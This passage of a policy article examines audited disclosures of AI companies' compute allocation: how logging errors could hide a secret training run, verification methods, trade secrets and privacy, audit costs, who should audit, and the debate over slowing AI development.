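If 6% means 6% of all the company's compute, it matters much more under a strict limit. A company that reported 64% capabilities research might really be using 70%, which would hardly change anyone's view of it. Now suppose the company had to keep capabilities research at or below 15%:

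| Where the 6% is | Reported share for capabilities | True share |
|---|---|---|
| There is no error | 15% | 15% |
| Labelled as customer service or other research | 15% | 21% |
| Labelled as idle | 15% | 21% |
| Missing from the log altogether | 15% | 20.1% |

The last figure is slightly lower because the company reports 15% of the 94% that the auditor can see, which is 14.1% of the true total. Adding the hidden 6% gives 20.1%. In each of the three cases with an error, the company would be doing 34–40% more capabilities research than the limit allowed.

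The worst case for an agreement that limits large training runs is that all of the 6% is missing and on well-connected machines. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, that would be 6,000 GPUs. At 40% MFU, they could do 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, seven and a half times the limit used in the earlier examples. They could instead run more than 270,000 one-day tests on eight GPUs each, which is the kind of research Lifland most wants the disclosures to cover.

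The leading companies have far more than 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s, and 6% of that is about 71,000. At the same efficiency, that many would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days. They could match Meta's computing budget for Llama 3 405B in about 16 days, which is only slightly longer than the period one disclosure would cover.

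With an error of 6%, an auditor could therefore show that a company had moved most of its compute from research to customers, as in the second example. The error would be much too large to rule out a secret training run at a company of that size. To rule one out, the auditor would have to establish separately how much of the 6% could be missing and whether the missing machines could work together.

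### Trade secrets and customers' privacy

If a company disclosed its compute use every two weeks, rivals could infer a lot from changes in the research share. A sudden rise might mean that the company had begun a large training run, and a fall could mean that it had finished one. Some people see this as an advantage. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily*, a proposal on an internet forum, would have each AI company publish audited figures for training and inference roughly every day. It is meant to keep any one company from getting so far ahead that the others can't catch up, and it notes that public companies already publish their cash flow.

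A company that objected to publishing figures on its compute use could still give the details to an auditor and publish only a broad summary or a statement that it had stayed within a limit. Lifland considers public figures desirable but less necessary than the auditor's check.

The auditor would still see the code and data, which may be the company's most valuable secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a closed computing environment that would check the work and release only a disclosure in a format agreed in advance. The company could rely on it to reveal nothing else, and the verifier could rely on the disclosure being accurate. Neither side would have to trust any digital part of the system, because they would repeat calculations on separate equipment, compare the results and physically monitor the machines.

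Proofs of inference could protect the secrets in some log entries. For example, an entry might record that a particular model answered a customer's request. Help Net Security points out that an outside evaluator normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company is serving. With a proof from FlashProve, the auditor could check the entry without seeing the model's weights. Because these proofs take a lot of computation, the auditor could check only a small sample of entries this way, and a proof would not show why the customer made the request.

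Transcripts of customers' conversations would help an auditor confirm that work listed as serving customers was really for them, but the transcripts can contain confidential material such as medical questions, legal advice or a company's unreleased software. Dean and Larsen would leave them out of the log for customers with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI company does not keep their text.

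That protects privacy but gives the auditor weaker evidence. If such customers accounted for half of the 19% in the first example, the auditor would have no transcripts for 9.5% of the company's compute, which is more than the 6% error. The auditor could still check that each customer existed, paid for the tokens and had no connection with the AI company's own research.

### The cost of an audit and the problem of definitions

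At thirty project descriptions every two weeks, each company would submit 780 a year, and somebody would have to write and check every one. Staff would also have to label jobs, maintain the log and answer the auditor's questions. Small companies might struggle with this, but for the largest ones the cost could be minor compared with their spending on chips. For example, an audit budget of 0.1% of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have been about $9 million.

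The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that verifiers can check now or in the near future, partly because compute is measurable and only a few companies have much of it. But measuring how many GPU-hours a job used is easier than deciding what the job was for or agreeing on which activities to count. Casper and colleagues knew of only two sets of public guidelines for this, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents the large AI companies.

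Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define capabilities research precisely, so they count anything with a positive effect on capabilities. This makes it harder for a company to relabel ordinary research as safety work. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company can't make its AI much more capable through work that isn't counted as capabilities research.

This rule could discourage safety research that also makes models more useful. If a project to reduce false answers made a model both safer and more capable, all of its GPU-hours would count towards the 15% limit, and it would compete for that allowance with projects that did nothing for safety. A company might then cut the safety project first because it earned less money. A regulator could list mixed projects separately, but companies would then have a reason to describe more of their research as mixed.

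A written definition would at least improve on OpenAI's 20% promise. If the auditor and the company disagreed about a project, they could publish the dispute and the GPU-hours involved. Readers could then see whether the disagreement affected 0.1% of the compute or 10%.

### Choosing the auditor

An auditor that depends on the company for fees and access may avoid difficult questions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a writer for the website Tech Policy Press, objects more broadly to the industry policing itself. Karpf grants that competition creates dangerous incentives, but points out that Anthropic, whose chief executive has called for a slower pace, was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

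In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the law require independent testing and audits, along with evaluators who work inside AI companies and have nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports these proposals but doubts that they are strong enough. He asks who would audit companies' risk reports and who would decide whether they were good enough, since a company could write one that met the rules without being candid. He also thinks the evaluators have received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies are protecting their intellectual property. An evaluator who could read the job log but not the code would have trouble finding misclassified research.

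Financial auditing is a partial model for disclosures about compute use. When Meta built a data centre in Louisiana through a separate venture, investors could not see the agreements that determined whether the venture's debts belonged on Meta's balance sheet. The accounting firm EY could read those agreements, and it explained how it had checked Meta's conclusion. Usvyatsky, in *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, praises EY for this explanation because audit reports often repeat the same general language every year. She notes, however, that EY left out details investors needed to judge for themselves who controlled the venture.

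A compute auditor could similarly examine private records and publish its reasoning. But it would need more than the company's documents, because someone hiding a cluster would leave it out of those documents. Lifland wants the government to support the auditors, which might give them the power to demand records from cloud companies and chip suppliers as well.

### Whether AI development should slow down

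Opponents of slowing AI may see little reason to pay for these audits, since the audits' designers want companies to do less capabilities research. In a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (extremely fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think the extra year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments would have to use it to agree on something more lasting.

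The Institute for Progress (IFP) takes a more conditional approach. It warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth, scientific discoveries and new medical treatments. It would first identify which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as into serving customers and developing new applications, only if it passed a threshold. To tell whether it had, a regulator would need some record of how much of that research the company was doing, even if the company never had to slow down.

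Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also supports preparing for a slowdown before it is clear that one is necessary, partly because a public backlash against AI could otherwise lead to badly designed rules, such as broad bans on new data centres.

People also disagree about whether the government or the company should judge when a slowdown is needed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a system in which the limits depend on how risky each company's work is. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods, and they could keep advancing when there was strong evidence that it was safe. But judging risk is subjective, which makes it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse the system. A fixed limit on compute is cruder but easier to check.

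Amodei wants AI development to slow but thinks that stopping it would be neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others think his plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

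Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders can't confirm this from the company's spending, since the GPUs cost the same whether or not they are training that model. With a complete workload log, an auditor could check that no large job of that kind had run in those weeks, and that the GPUs had not been used for preparatory experiments that made up for the delay.

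That kind of evidence could matter to Anthropic's competitors, because a company is more likely to accept a limit if it can verify that its rivals are keeping to theirs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will not otherwise slow down on its own, and that it wants other steps to apply to the whole industry. Larsen and Dean hope that voluntary disclosures would encourage companies to compete over who is more responsible.

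Governments may find it difficult to make the disclosures compulsory. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that no existing American statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, so an agency that tried to regulate it under current law would have uncertain legal authority, and a new law could come too late under the project's own forecasts. Larsen and Dean answer that companies should start now, so that a legislature could write rules around logs and audits that companies had already built and tested.
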